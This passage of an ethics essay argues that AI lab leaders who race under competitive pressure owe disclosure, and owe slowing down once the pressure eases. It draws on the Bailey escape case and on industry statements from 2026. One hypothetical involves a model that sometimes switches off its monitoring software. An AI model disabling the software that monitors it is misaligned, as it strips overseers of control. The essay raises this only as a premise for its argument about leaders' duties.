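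The trial judge wanted to know what the men had done after they got away. Bailey said he had people call the jail but stayed away because he would still have been under threat of death. Walker said he had telephoned the FBI three times. He could not remember the name of the agent he spoke to, and the agent assigned to his escape said nobody had told him of any call. The fourth man, James Cogdell, who had a separate trial, said he "may have written letters", and the judge replied that he could testify only about what he had actually done. The judge did not let either jury consider duress, and all four men were convicted.

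An appeals court ordered new trials, but the Supreme Court reversed in 1980 by six votes to two. The majority held that escape is a continuing offence, so a prisoner must account for staying away as well as for leaving. Anyone who pleads duress or necessity must offer some evidence that he made "a bona fide effort to surrender or return to custody" once the pressure no longer compelled him. The majority rejected the prisoners' argument that their failure to return should be only one factor for the jury, and added that "vague and necessarily self-serving statements" about future good intentions were not enough. *Defenses -- Duress*, part of a Justice Department manual for federal prosecutors, gives the same rule.

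Surrender could have put the prisoners back in the same cellblock, and by Walker's account, the FBI would not promise him otherwise. So the coercion arguably never ended, and the two dissenters thought there was enough evidence for a jury to consider. The majority answered that without some duty to return, the law against escape would mean very little.

The reasoning in *Bailey* is useful for any wrong that continues over time, as racing does. A lab leader chooses again with each training run, so an excuse for approving one run does not cover approving the next. The case itself interprets a statute about escape and has no legal bearing on AI companies.

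### What a leader owes after giving way

If competition wholly or partly excuses a chief executive for a training run he thinks is reckless, it excuses only what the pressure made him do. A bank clerk who opens the safe because robbers are holding his wife has an excuse for opening it, but not for pocketing some of the money. Similarly, a rival's progress may push a lab to train its next model on time, but it seldom forces the lab to skip a two-day safety test or refuse outside evaluators. It is especially hard to excuse a leader who lobbies against rules that would bind every competitor equally, because those rules would relieve the pressure he complains about. Every precaution takes time and small delays add up, so it is fair to ask whether skipping a particular precaution meaningfully improved the lab's position against its rivals.

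He must also tell the public the truth about the danger. The people a model might harm cannot protect themselves, or ask their government to protect them, if the company tells them there is nothing to worry about. A frank test report may frighten customers, and critics may dismiss it as hype, as Amodei says they have done with Anthropic's warnings. But these are ordinary business setbacks, and a leader can still withhold details that would help an attacker.

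The Guidelines also once had a section on voluntary disclosure, which let judges reduce the sentence of someone who revealed a crime that the authorities would probably never have found, but not of someone who confessed because discovery was near. In the same way, a lab that publishes a worrying result nobody else could have found deserves more credit than one that publishes it the day before a newspaper does. Late candour can still have value. Shaya Zarkesh's letter to his former colleagues, for example, came about three months after he left Anthropic.

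The leader must also slow down when the pressure eases. The escaped prisoners had to approach the authorities, not just wait for the police to find them. A leader should likewise look for chances to slow down, for instance when a competitor has a setback or offers to pause, or when his company has raised enough money to last for years. What he does then is also evidence of why he hurried before. Even the prisoners in *Bailey* accepted that their failure to surrender might cast doubt on why they had left. If a leader blames investors for his haste but keeps up the same pace after they stop pushing, they were probably never the main reason.

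### Whether the statements of September 2026 eased the pressure

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's first essay within nine hours of its publication on 12 September 2026. Musk had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. But Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that some other industry leaders bristled at the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

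Such statements should weaken a leader's excuse for racing, but none of the four men named a date or the length of a delay. A leader also gives up little by endorsing a slowdown when legislators are threatening to impose one.

A rival's public endorsement of slowing may not be enough to make pausing worthwhile. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that his main rival would match a short pause. Suppose also that a willing rival would be 90 per cent likely to endorse slowing in public, and an unwilling one 60 per cent likely. Out of 100 such rivals, 9 of the 10 willing ones and 54 of the 90 unwilling ones would endorse it. An endorsement should therefore raise the leader's estimate to 9 in 63, or about 14 per cent. That is slightly below the one in six, or about 17 per cent, above which pausing was worthwhile in the earlier example of a short pause that the lab could end if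 nobody followed.

Suppose the rival makes a sacrifice that an unwilling company would make only 10 per cent of the time. Nine willing and nine unwilling rivals would make it, so the chance that this rival is willing rises to 50 per cent. The figures are invented, but they help to explain why Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in making any commitment to pacing verifiable.

On this reasoning, the companies' actions that autumn should have changed a leader's expectations more than their statements on 12 September. Altman promised to admit evaluators too, Anthropic began working with them, and both companies held back some training before the end of November. OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence because they followed accidents and because the first came before the September statements. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that first pause in August.

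David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to win rules that favour the big companies. This is too harsh, because a leader can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still think it pointless to slow down alone. Sacks has a better case about smaller steps, since Altman himself said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

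Other pressures had not eased at all. Berkowitz notes that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart, and ABC News lists President Trump's resistance among the obstacles. But Amodei puts the American lead over China at 6 to 12 months at most. Unless the real lead is much shorter, competition from China hardly excuses a leader for refusing a six-week delay, though it may excuse refusing a delay of a year.

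The pressure also differed between labs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares. The lead gave Amodei room to slow down, but the coming sale gave him a reason to impress investors. He announced the six-week training delay 11 days after the shares began trading. That timing roughly fits a duty to slow down when the pressure eases, though a stricter judge would say that a company in the lead could have started slowing down in September.

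In a late November statement, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman still called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and credited competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. Those may be good reasons to compete, but a leader who gives them cannot describe competition only as something that other companies force on him.

The September statements therefore weakened the excuse for refusing a short delay that rivals could match and outsiders could check, but did little to weaken the excuse for refusing a long one. A leader who proposed a four-week delay to his competitors and kept a record of their refusals would have something like the evidence that the prisoners in *Bailey* lacked. If he only posted his agreement online, he would have evidence of little more than good intentions.

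### Disclosure and reassurance after the same decision

Two hypothetical chief executives, Ruth and Martin, run labs that are each a month behind the same rival. At both labs, tests show that the newest model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. Ruth and Martin each think the next training run should wait two months for a fix. Both approve it immediately because their investors are afraid of falling further behind and threaten to replace them.

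Within a week Ruth publishes the test results, leaving out details that someone could misuse. She says she thinks the run is premature and explains what her investors threatened. She also lets outside evaluators watch the run and promises to stop it if the rival delays by a month or more. Martin tells a television interviewer that his model has passed the toughest tests in the industry and that the public has no reason to worry.

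Ruth and Martin deserve about the same blame for approving the runs, since they gave way to the same pressure over the same danger. Publishing the results doesn't by itself make Ruth's model safer, and some people may think worse of her because she has admitted that she knew better. But Martin knew just as much, and he added a deception that his investors had not asked for. The deception also makes it harder for regulators or his own staff to stop him. He might say that the same pressure excuses the lie, because the truth would have driven customers away, but that argument would excuse almost any deception by a company short of business.

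Three weeks later the rival announces a six-week delay, and its evaluators confirm it. Ruth now has to stop her run. If she carries on, she loses her excuse, and anyone who read her promise can see that. Martin has the same duty to stop, but hardly anyone outside his company knows he has a reason to stop.
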